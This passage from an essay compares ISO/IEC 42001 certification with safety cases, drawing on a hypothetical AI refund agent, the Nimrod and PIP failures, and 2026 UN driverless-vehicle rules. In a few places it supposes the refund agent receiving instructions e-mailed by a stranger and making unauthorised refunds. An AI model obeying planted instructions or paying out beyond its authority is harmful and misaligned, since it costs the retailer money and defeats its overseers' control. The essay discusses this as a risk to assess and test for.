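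Several more general provisions are still relevant to agents. The impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse, which by now includes a stranger e-mailing instructions to the refund agent. An Annex A control calls for event logs at least while a system is in use, and without them nobody could work out why the agent paid a particular refund. Annex B suggests giving human reviewers the authority to override a system's decisions, and considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate at all. A retailer that followed these provisions conscientiously would think hard about the agent's autonomy.

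The standard has no requirements specific to AI agents, such as rules on which tools an agent may use, how much it may spend, or whether it may delegate a task to another agent. Darapaneni and colleagues explain that this is because a management system governs an organisation's processes, whereas a check on each action is a property of the AI system itself. The $200 ceiling is such a check. The retailer can list it as a control, but it could also replace the ceiling with a manager's weekly review of refunds and justify that choice in its statement of applicability.

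Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the gap with an invented company whose AI system reads chest X-rays and can order further tests without human approval. The company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its system might read a note that the patient declines further testing and book the test anyway, and they argue that none of the rules the company had satisfied would have prevented or recorded the mistake. The claim about recording seems slightly unfair, since a company that had adopted the standard's control on event logs might well have a record.

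They also score six sets of AI rules from 0 to 3 on how far each reaches different parts of an AI system. ISO/IEC 42001 gets a 1 for both the agent and its actions, which by their definition means it reaches them only indirectly or through voluntary guidance. The scores are their own judgement, but their mistake about clause 6.1.2 doesn't invalidate the two for ISO/IEC 42001. If anything, a mention in the annexes fits the definition of a 1 better than a binding requirement would.

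### Certificate and safety case side by side

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An organisation's management of AI, within a stated scope | One deployment |
| Assertion | The management system conforms to the standard | The risk is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting |
| Evidence | Policies, records and interviews, which auditors sample | Test results, design limits and operating records, each attached to a claim |
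| Judge | A certification body, using published requirements | A regulator, independent reviewer or responsible manager, weighing the argument |
| Treatment of change | The organisation reassesses by its own procedure, and auditors return each year | A new model, tool or permission reopens the argument |
| What counts as failure | The organisation does not meet a requirement | A claim is false, or a serious defeater has no answer |

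The last row matters most in practice. Suppose the refund agent makes 15 unauthorised refunds in a year. The first subclaim of its safety case, that the number would stay below ten, is then false, and somebody has to decide whether the agent should keep its access to the payment system. The certificate, however, can remain valid. If staff recorded the refunds, found the cause and corrected it, the auditors might even regard the episode as evidence that the management system works.

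Conversely, the retailer could eventually lose its certificate for skipping its internal audit and management review, even if the agent performed perfectly. The argument about the agent would still be as strong as before.

### How far does the contrast hold?

ISO/IEC 42001 does require work on individual systems, so a certificate and a safety case are closer than they look in the table. The retailer has to determine the risks of each AI system or group of similar systems, given its use and context, and assess the effects on people in the specific setting where it deploys the system. It also has to check that its risk treatments work and have somebody accept the remaining risk. If it does all this properly, it will have much of the material for a safety case, including a list of hazards, a limit on acceptable risk and some test results.

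Besides checking that documents exist, the auditors can also challenge poor work on a system. The standard requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". Suppose the refund agent's file supports a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10,000 with 300 tests, none of which failed. By the rule of three, those tests rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100. An auditor who knew this could fairly object that the retailer had not shown that its controls were effective.

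But the auditor might not open that file, or might not know the rule of three. More importantly, the standard doesn't require the retailer to explain why its evidence is good enough. The risk assessment may record the likelihood of fraud as "low" and attach the test report without the reasoning that connects the two. A safety case gives the reviewer that reasoning to examine. The reviewer can also reject the limit itself, by arguing that ten wrong refunds are too many or that the retailer should count wrongful refusals as well. An auditor has much less basis for objecting to a limit that is lawful and properly approved.

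The safety case also contains claims about the organisation. The fourth subclaim in the refund agent's safety case is that staff detect errors and reverse them in time, which depends on training, staffing and who has the authority to act. The assumption that the supplier will give notice of changes depends on a contract. A management system deals with these matters, and the careful engineer who works alone would struggle to support claims about them. The claims still have to be about this agent. A company-wide training policy doesn't show that the people who check refunds on a Saturday night would notice a sudden run of refunds.

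The certificate is clearly stronger in one respect, because it requires regular outside review. It expires after three years, and an outside auditor with prescribed qualifications visits every year in between. The retailer can write a safety case for its own use, show it to no one outside the company, and let it go out of date. If the engineer who wrote it left, her colleagues might not open it again until money went missing. An auditor who sampled the refund agent would ask when somebody last assessed its risks and expect to see a record.

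## How have safety cases and certified management systems failed?

A safety case can be wrong from the start. Britain's Ministry of Defence had a completed safety case for its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing everyone on board. Regular audits of a company's processes can also miss years of fraud, as they did at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

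### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Helmand province. A fire then broke out in the lower fuselage, in a bay the crew could not reach, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's inquiry concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and come into contact with a pipe carrying very hot air.

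According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft had broken. The hot pipe and the valve that released surplus fuel both worked as designed. But the valve was just in front of the pipe's bay, so escaping fuel could run back along the fuselage and seep in. Inspectors could have tested each part separately and found nothing wrong. Finding the hazard required considering the two parts together, and the safety case was the best opportunity to do that.

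Regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*.

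The result contained plain errors of fact. The Military Aviation Authority lists several that concern the fire:

- The authors recorded that the bay had a system for detecting and suppressing fires. It had neither.
- They stated that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines were starting. In fact, crews used it throughout a flight to supply extra air conditioning.
- They relied on insulation around the pipe, but the insulation had gaps, and parts of the pipework had none.
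- They put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. By 2006, operational Nimrods were leaking about once a fortnight.

If the one-in-a-million rate applied to a whole aircraft, almost 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly day and night to produce one leak a fortnight. The people who flew and repaired the aircraft at RAF Kinloss could have corrected most of these mistakes in an afternoon. But they did not help write the safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that very few of them knew it existed.

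The case was also unfinished. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the hazard that probably destroyed XV230 was in both groups. According to the Review's executive summary, the company deliberately hid the scale of the unfinished work when it handed the case over in 2004. The Ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully. It approved the work, and later classified the fire hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports. (BAE's response to the Review, in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, was that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident.)

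Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but much of it came from different conditions. Engineers had added the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the RAF was flying the ageing fleet harder than before. A hot-air pipe had also burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, during work on the safety case.

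The Ministry's management failed along with its safety case. The project team did not follow its own safety management plan, and chapter 13 of the Review criticises the failure to monitor trends in fuel leaks. The organisation that supported the fleet was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A working management system would have given the leak records to the people estimating the likelihood of leaks.

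Audits of the safety case would not necessarily have helped. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had already told the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the Ministry to keep them, provided that its own staff wrote them and front-line crews had a major role. According to his statement of December 2009, the Ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for an independent airworthiness authority.

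The retailer could easily make an error like the one about the fire-suppression system. Its safety case might record that the payment software refuses any refund without a matching order, even though an employee has switched that check off to clear a backlog after Christmas. The retailer could discover this by asking the people who handle refunds every day.

### The PIP breast implants

Under EU law at the time, a manufacturer of breast implants needed approval from a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer chose the notified body and paid for its work. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, whose job included auditing PIP's quality management system, examining the implants' design, and monitoring the company, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

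This arrangement was more demanding than certification to a management-system standard because it covered the design of a particular product. PIP's approved design specified medical silicone, but for years the company put industrial silicone in its implants. The French authorities established this in 2010, and a French court later convicted PIP's founder and several managers of fraud.

TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland also didn't test finished implants or go through PIP's purchasing records. By comparing those records with sales, an auditor could have seen that PIP had bought too little approved silicone for the number of implants it had sold.

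Elisabeth Schmitt had PIP implants fitted in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. By then PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice, which replied in February 2017 (case C-219/15), what the law had required of the auditor.

The Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. It could rely on data from the manufacturer (DW, *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*), but it had to act once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements (ruling quoted in Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). If the manufacturer is committing fraud, an auditor who relies on what it provides is unlikely to find the evidence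 that would oblige the auditor to look further.

The Court also held that notified bodies do this work to protect the people who will use the devices, but it left national courts to decide whether those people could claim damages from a notified body that failed in its duties (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that judgment in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent. A 2017 EU regulation now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of such devices at least once every five years, and to test samples.

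The retailer could deceive an auditor in much the same way. It might test the refund agent with an expensive model, show the auditor the excellent results, and then run the agent on a cheaper model. Every document would be in order. The auditor could discover the switch from the model invoices, but would have to ask for them.

### Do safety cases encourage people to look for good news?

BAE's engineers produced an argument that the Nimrod was safe because that was their task. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who specialises in the safety of complex systems, thinks this is a weakness of the method and not just of that company. Her main objection, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), which favours safety cases, puts this first among her criticisms and notes that they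 echo Haddon-Cave's.

An engineer can cite clean tests and years without accidents and never learn how the system might fail. Leveson proposes that engineers instead assume the system is unsafe and search for ways it could cause harm. They should do this during design, while they can still fix the problems they find. An engineer doing this for the Nimrod might have asked where fuel would go if the valve released it.

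Tim Kelly of York described a similar problem. If engineers write the safety case after finishing the design and it reveals a flaw, redesign may cost too much. They then write what Kelly calls an "apologetic safety case", in which, as Haddon-Cave quotes him, "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

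Practitioners have given Leveson several answers. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, the former offshore regulator Peter Wilkinson accepts her point about bias but says that is why British and Australian regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously. He thinks she neglects the regulator's role. She had also presented the US Navy's nuclear submarines as a better model. Wilkinson replies that one organisation with a few classes of submarine can write detailed rules for them, but offshore platforms differ too much for this.

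This is a good defence of safety cases in industries with a strong regulator. It is less useful to the retailer, which has to find someone to challenge its case. The defence also assumes that the regulator stays sceptical. According to a participant's summary in a 2014 discussion among safety engineers, part of Leveson's argument is that regulators who read a safety case start to think like the people who wrote it.

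In the same discussion, Ladkin (*NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, 2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer from the bias "in spades", since they too assess evidence from people who want approval. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), knew of companies that present the same evidence about the same equipment in both settings, and saw no systematic difference in how assessors treated it. If there is none, Leveson is wrong to single out safety cases. But assessors in both settings could still be biased, and nobody in the discussion offered a measurement.

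Other researchers have tried to build Leveson's remedy into the method. One attempt, Assurance 2.0, includes a search for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby develop it further in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024). Searching for defeaters would help an engineer who was honestly overconfident, but it would have done little for the Nimrod, where the people responsible for finding faults didn't read the reports.

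### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". By contrast, *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) claims that the North Sea's recurring major accidents stopped after safety cases were introduced.

Neither claim is well supported. Wilkinson points out that Leveson gave no source for hers and that published North Sea figures don't support it. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the rules took effect, so they can't show what the rules changed. Zotov's before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of safety cases from that of everything else that changed after the Piper Alpha disaster, including the regulator, the technology and the industry's fear of another disaster. Major disasters are also rare enough that a decade without one may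 be luck.

The alternative is to ask people who use safety cases. A 2003 review by the Vectra Group, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. Opinions about the effect on safety culture were more mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

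NASA has sponsored the most substantial attempt to find out whether assurance cases in general work. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in different fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. Two years later they investigated the question itself and extracted seven claims that supporters make, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better, and improve the allocation of responsibility.

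Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call this work valuable but note that it rests entirely on published literature and interviews. The literature contained very little systematic evidence, and people who have spent years writing safety cases are likely to think the time was well spent. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor", even though they belong to York's safety-case community.

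They also explain why better evidence is hard to get. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manager will pay engineers to assure the same system twice so that researchers can compare the results. Moreover, a safety case should be compared with whatever else the engineers would have done with the time. Suppose the retailer's engineers spend six weeks writing a safety case and find two flaws in the refund agent. If they would have found five by sending it hostile e-mails for six weeks, writing the safety case was the wrong choice, even though it made the agent safer.

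### Do certified companies have fewer injuries?

Researchers know more about certificates than about safety cases, because thousands of companies hold certificates and many governments count workplace injuries. But careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, which makes its effect harder to measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that certified retailers average 8 unauthorised refunds a year and uncertified ones average 12. If the certified group averaged 9 before certification and the other group stayed at 12, selection accounts for three of the four refunds separating the groups, and certification can explain only one.

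A customer choosing between two retailers might not care which explanation is right, since the certified retailer is safer either way, but it matters a great deal to a retailer deciding whether to get certified or a government deciding whether to require certification. Companies that seek certification only because the law requires it may differ from those that chose it voluntarily.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California and compared those that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so a large effect would have been surprising.

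OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, dealt directly with health and safety at work. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) examined 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets. After certification, safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability improved by more than would otherwise have been expected of each company. The gains were larger in companies with more complex and more tightly coupled operations, where trouble in one part could spread quickly to others.

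This design removes differences that existed before certification, but companies don't choose at random when to get certified. If a new chief executive hires better managers, replaces old machinery and applies for a certificate in the same year, the effects of the other changes will look like effects of the certificate. The improvement in profits makes it more plausible that other changes were involved, since it is hard to see why safety paperwork alone would increase sales.

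Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel's *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (2024) matched records from several of the world's largest certification companies with detailed injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It found evidence that safer workplaces were more likely to become certified and that injuries fell further after certification. An OHSAS 18001 certificate was therefore some evidence of safety, though partly because of the kind of company that applied for one.

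Averages like these also hide companies that seek a certificate for show. For *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed ISO 9000-certified companies in China. All had passed an audit, but some followed the standard in their daily work and others did so mainly on paper. Companies complied more fully when their customers monitored them and were likely to punish lapses. The retailer's customers can't easily do either, because they see only their own refunds.

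These findings may not carry over to ISO/IEC 42001. A factory with a safety management system can count its injuries and see whether they fall, but a company that manages AI may not discover many of the harms it causes. For example, customers wrongly refused by an AI refund agent may give up without complaining.

### Who could have refused approval?

The Ministry's Nimrod team hired both BAE Systems, which wrote most of the safety case, and QinetiQ, which was supposed to check it. PIP likewise appointed the company that audited it. Clients pay for most audits, and a reviewer paid this way can still be honest. But an adviser who delays a project may not get the next contract, and a manufacturer that dislikes its notified body can look for another.

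QinetiQ could have seen the danger more easily than TÜV Rheinland. It had access to BAE's reports on the Nimrod and could have asked why so many hazards were still open, so a more careful reading would probably have been enough. TÜV Rheinland's client, PIP, was actively deceiving it, and even a careful reader of PIP's documents could have missed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland needed evidence that PIP had not prepared, such as an implant from a hospital shelf or a supplier's own record of what PIP had bought.

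QinetiQ could have withheld its signature, and TÜV Rheinland could have withheld the approval PIP needed to sell its implants lawfully in the EU, but neither had enough reason to refuse. An offshore regulator is better placed to do so, because an operator whose safety case it rejects can't hire a different regulator. The French judgments against TÜV Rheinland may give certifiers more reason to refuse by making careless approvals expensive.

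The retailer poses too small a risk to have its own regulator, but it can choose who reviews the refund agent and on what terms. It could let the reviewer pick refunds from the ledger and trace each one back to an order, without telling the refund team which ones. It could also have the reviewer report to a manager who gains nothing from an early launch and can revoke the agent's access to the payment system.

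## How are driverless vehicles approved with both?

To get a driverless vehicle approved under new United Nations rules, a manufacturer needs both an audited safety management system and a safety case. The UN forum where governments negotiate common vehicle standards voted for the rules on 24 June 2026. They cover automated driving systems, meaning hardware and software that do all of the driving under stated conditions, whether or not the system needs a person who can take over. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reproduces the forum's session reports. In one of them, Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

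### Why vehicle tests were not enough

The rule of three partly explains why test driving alone can't easily show that driverless cars are safe. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when RAND published *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). The paper calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they did no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years, and the company would have changed the software many times by then.

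A manufacturer can run far fewer, harder tests instead, but someone has to think of them. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while their software was driving, and relied on an operator behind the wheel, who was looking at a television show on her phone.

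A test with a pedestrian in the middle of the block could have exposed the fault in the software, but engineers who hadn't considered such pedestrians were unlikely to run it. No test of the car would have revealed how Uber supervised its operators. Some months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each test car. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators contributed to the crash, and it attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system.

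The EU drew a similar conclusion in its rules for fully automated vehicles. According to the recitals of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), automated driving systems are too complex to approve on performance requirements and tests alone. Manufacturers must also document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk, and must have a safety management system. The rules covered only vehicles in set areas, on set routes or in automated parking.

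### Two treaties and a disputed date

The UN forum set out harmonised technical requirements in two documents, each under a different treaty. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU and Japan. Most members require an authority to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members also include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech (2026) calls GTRs non-binding templates, because each country decides whether and how to put them into its own law.

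Twelve members, including China, the EU, Russia and the United States, established the GTR by consensus, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Each is now expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of it, and to explain in writing if it can't. A vote in favour may therefore change little domestically. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, predicts that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its regulations.

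Accounts conflict on when the rules take effect. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month. The treaty notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object to the binding Regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will be considered adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. It won't apply in countries that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it from that date.

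The quality of the approving authority matters because, under mutual recognition, a careless assessment in one country could put a vehicle on the roads of many others. Switzerland asked whether the Regulation's requirements for competent authorities also covered countries that merely receive an approval. Britain's representative replied that they covered only the authority granting it.

### What the management system must contain

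The management system has to cover the driving system's whole life, from development and production to operation on the road. Sidley lists periodic independent audits, both internal and external, among the requirements.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the approval authority, or a technical service it appoints, must check that the company's safety policy states its principles and objectives and recognises the risks inherent in automated driving. The policy must also set out who is responsible for safety, give evidence of commitment to it, and explain how the company involves its staff in a culture of safety. Other provisions deal with staff competence, training plans and communication.

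The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US carmakers' lobby, describes the rest in detail in its paragraph-by-paragraph review of the January draft of the GTR. Experts amended the draft before the June vote, so the final text may differ in places. The draft required a process for managing risk. Manufacturers also had to pass safety requirements down to their suppliers and keep records of having done so. The Alliance supported the GTR but objected that the draft did not specify how often audits should take place or make clear what qualifications auditors needed.

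These gaps are surprising because the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates require yearly visits and even specify how many hours of training auditors need. The Alliance also complained that regulating a company's processes does not establish a minimum level of safety. That is true, but under the UN rules a manufacturer needs more than a management system to get approval.

### What the safety case must claim

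The manufacturer has to claim that its driving system is free from unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". It makes this claim only for the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to drive. For a truck, these might be a particular stretch of motorway, a maximum speed, and any weather except heavy rain or snow. The manufacturer then identifies hazards within that domain, explains how it has dealt with them, and organises everything as claims, arguments and evidence.

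The draft also stated that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance thought no driving system could meet this requirement, since sensors get dirty and other road users are unpredictable. A developer couldn't honestly promise it in a safety case either. But the rules also require the system to reduce the severity of a collision it can't avoid, which clearly implies that some collisions will happen.

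The comparison with a human driver is hard to apply because the rules don't attach a number to it. Consumer Reports (2026), which wants strict regulation, and the Alliance, which wants flexible regulation, both complained that the draft lacked objective criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed text for the official guidance would have each manufacturer explain how it interprets the comparison. The manufacturer could use a model of a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour, or a combination of approaches.

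The choice of which human drivers to compare against can change whether a vehicle passes. In the EU's 2022 rules, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers on some route have 10 injury crashes per 10 million miles, and that 4 of these involve drunk or exhausted drivers who account for very little of the mileage. Careful drivers would then have about 6. A driverless truck with 8 could pass if compared with all human drivers but fail if compared with careful ones.

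### How tests check the case

The safety case goes to the approval authority under the binding Regulation, and to whichever assessor the country designates under the GTR. The draft also required an independent review of the case but did not specify whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer. The Alliance wanted to allow employees who are organisationally separate from the team. An outside reviewer can also be careless, as QinetiQ was with the Nimrod safety case.

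Manufacturers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and the authority assesses whether the test environments are suitable. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its truck can stop for a broken-down car around a bend, and supports this with 50,000 simulated approaches. To check whether the simulated brakes and sensors behave like real ones, the assessor could compare some simulated runs with the same runs on a track. If the real truck needs ten metres more to stop than the simulator predicted, all 50,000 results are in doubt, because they depend on the same model of the brakes.

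The authority may also run its own confirmatory tests. It can't try every situation, but it can check whether the vehicle behaves as predicted in the safety case. The Alliance complained that the draft did not define which situations the authority would test, and suggested auditing the manufacturer's own tests instead. But some unpredictability is useful, as the pre-announced audits at PIP showed.

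A more troubling objection from the Alliance is that no country currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft required. Carmakers have an obvious interest in saying so, but if they are right, the first approvals under the Regulation will deserve less confidence than the text suggests.

### What manufacturers must report

Manufacturers still have duties after approval. Consumer Reports describes three levels of reporting in the draft: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. Vehicles must also record safety-related data so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

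Deciding what counts as serious has been difficult. The draft's thresholds included an injury needing "medical attention" and damage that required a tow. The Alliance pointed out that "medical attention" might include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. A minor knock to a sensor can also stop a driverless car from moving, so a trivial accident may require a tow.

Consumer Reports wanted US regulators to collect the distance driven as well, because ten crashes in a million miles is a much worse record than ten in a hundred million. Even with the mileage, regulators learn about danger slowly from crashes, so the European Commission has studied warning signs that precede them. Its October 2026 analysis, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covered 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance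 and 1 is perfect. A manufacturer that saw its vehicles following too closely could act before anyone was hurt.

### When one of the two fails

The Alliance asked for a clearer explanation of how the management system relates to the safety case. A failure in either can undermine the other, though in different ways.

Suppose a supplier changes the coating on a camera lens and the purchasing department doesn't tell the engineers. The management system has failed to catch the change, and the safety case now rests on tests of a camera the truck no longer has. The truck may be as safe as before, but nobody can know that until someone tests the new lens. If the same department buys parts for five models, all five safety cases have the same problem.

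Suppose the trucks in service brake for shadows far more often than the safety case claims. That claim is false, and the manufacturer has to correct the software or restrict where the trucks drive. The management system may not have failed, because engineers can miss an unusual hazard even in a well-run company. But if staff had been reporting the braking for months and nobody acted, the management system failed too, and an authority would have reason to doubt the manufacturer's other safety cases.

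Consumer Reports supported requiring both a safety case and a safety management system because software changes after approval, and a company needs working processes to keep its safety claims true. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed explicitly linking problems found in service to corrective action and a review of the approval. The Commission seems to have thought the text adopted in June did not make those links explicit enough.

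### How companies build the case

The UN rules leave manufacturers to work out much of the argument. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, can help. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case should address, including software development, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. It does not set a minimum level of driving performance or prescribe particular road tests. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the case. For example, if a truck drifts out of its lane more often than the case allows, a claim is false even if the next lane was empty. An independent assessor must examine the case, but can be an employee of the same company.

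Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, bought Uber's self-driving division in January 2021. Later that year it published a safety case framework with five main claims, under headings that Uber's division had adopted after the Tempe crash.

| Heading | Claim, in short | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | The vehicle |
| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when something breaks | The vehicle |
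| Continuously improving | The company finds and resolves safety problems | The organisation |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | The vehicle |
| Trustworthy | The company deserves trust | The organisation |

An audit of Aurora's management system could support the third and fifth claims, but it would provide very little support for the first. Similarly, a perfect stopping distance would not show that Aurora listens to employees who report problems. The top claim, that the vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads, depends on all five.

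Before its first driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, Aurora regularly published the percentage of the safety case for that route that it had completed. This was more informative than a promise to launch when ready, but a percentage doesn't show how important the unfinished parts are. A case that is 99% complete may still lack the argument about pedestrians. A few weeks after the launch, the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked for a person in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, although it maintained that the truck didn't need one.

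Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, divides hazards into those that come from the system's architecture, from its behaviour on the road, and from running the service (*Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò and colleagues, 2023). For example, a failed sensor would belong to the first group, a badly judged turn to the second, and a passenger who leaves a door open to the third. Controlling hazards in the last group depends heavily on staff, including the remote assistants who answer a vehicle's requests for guidance. Waymo has reported that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited its remote-assistance programme. The audit is useful evidence for claims about those assistants, but it doesn't show whether the taxi as a whole is safe.

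Waymo's researchers also compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). That is strong evidence about injuries, but it is well short of the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed for evidence about deaths. Neither Waymo nor Aurora has published a complete safety case with all its evidence, so outsiders can examine the argument's structure much more easily than they can check whether it is true.

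### Changes already under discussion

Governments are still working out how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) says that a draft guide may come up for adoption in March 2027. The guide is meant to help authorities interpret the rules consistently, and a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* says it adds no new requirements.

Some of the amendments governments proposed in October 2026 would fix problems in the text. Britain found requirements that the text provides no way to assess, as well as assessment provisions for things it doesn't require. The Commission wanted common audit provisions, mutual recognition of management-system certificates, measurable reporting thresholds, and an emergency plan for fleet-wide failures.

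Two other papers, one British and one Japanese, raise questions that would be familiar to the retailer. Britain considered whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, as it does with tyres and lights. A supplier could then avoid a new assessment for each vehicle, but it might withhold information from the vehicle's manufacturer, and legal responsibility could become unclear. Japan proposed studying "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. With such a model, investigators may struggle to reproduce an accident or find its cause.

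The Netherlands proposed an AI management system alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as aligned with ISO/IEC 42001, among other standards. It would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, and would avoid the need for separate AI test procedures or a new approval whenever the model changes.

The first part is sensible, since a company that keeps poor records of its training data will have trouble explaining a failure. The second part relies too heavily on the management system, because an update that followed every procedure might still make the vehicle worse at recognising cyclists. An authority could reasonably exempt small changes from a full new approval, but it would need evidence about the updated vehicle to know which changes were small.

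The United States is moving more slowly. Its manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts after vehicles are on the road. The Alliance argues that NHTSA has no legal authority to require approval of a safety case in advance. Consumer Reports warns that, without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". NHTSA sought views on the draft GTR in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), then opened a second, year-long consultation on 31 July 2026. It plans to update its guidance in chapters, which may cover safety management systems and safety cases. The guidance will be voluntary. In 2019, after the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require safety self-assessments from developers and evaluate them.

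### What carries over to a software agent

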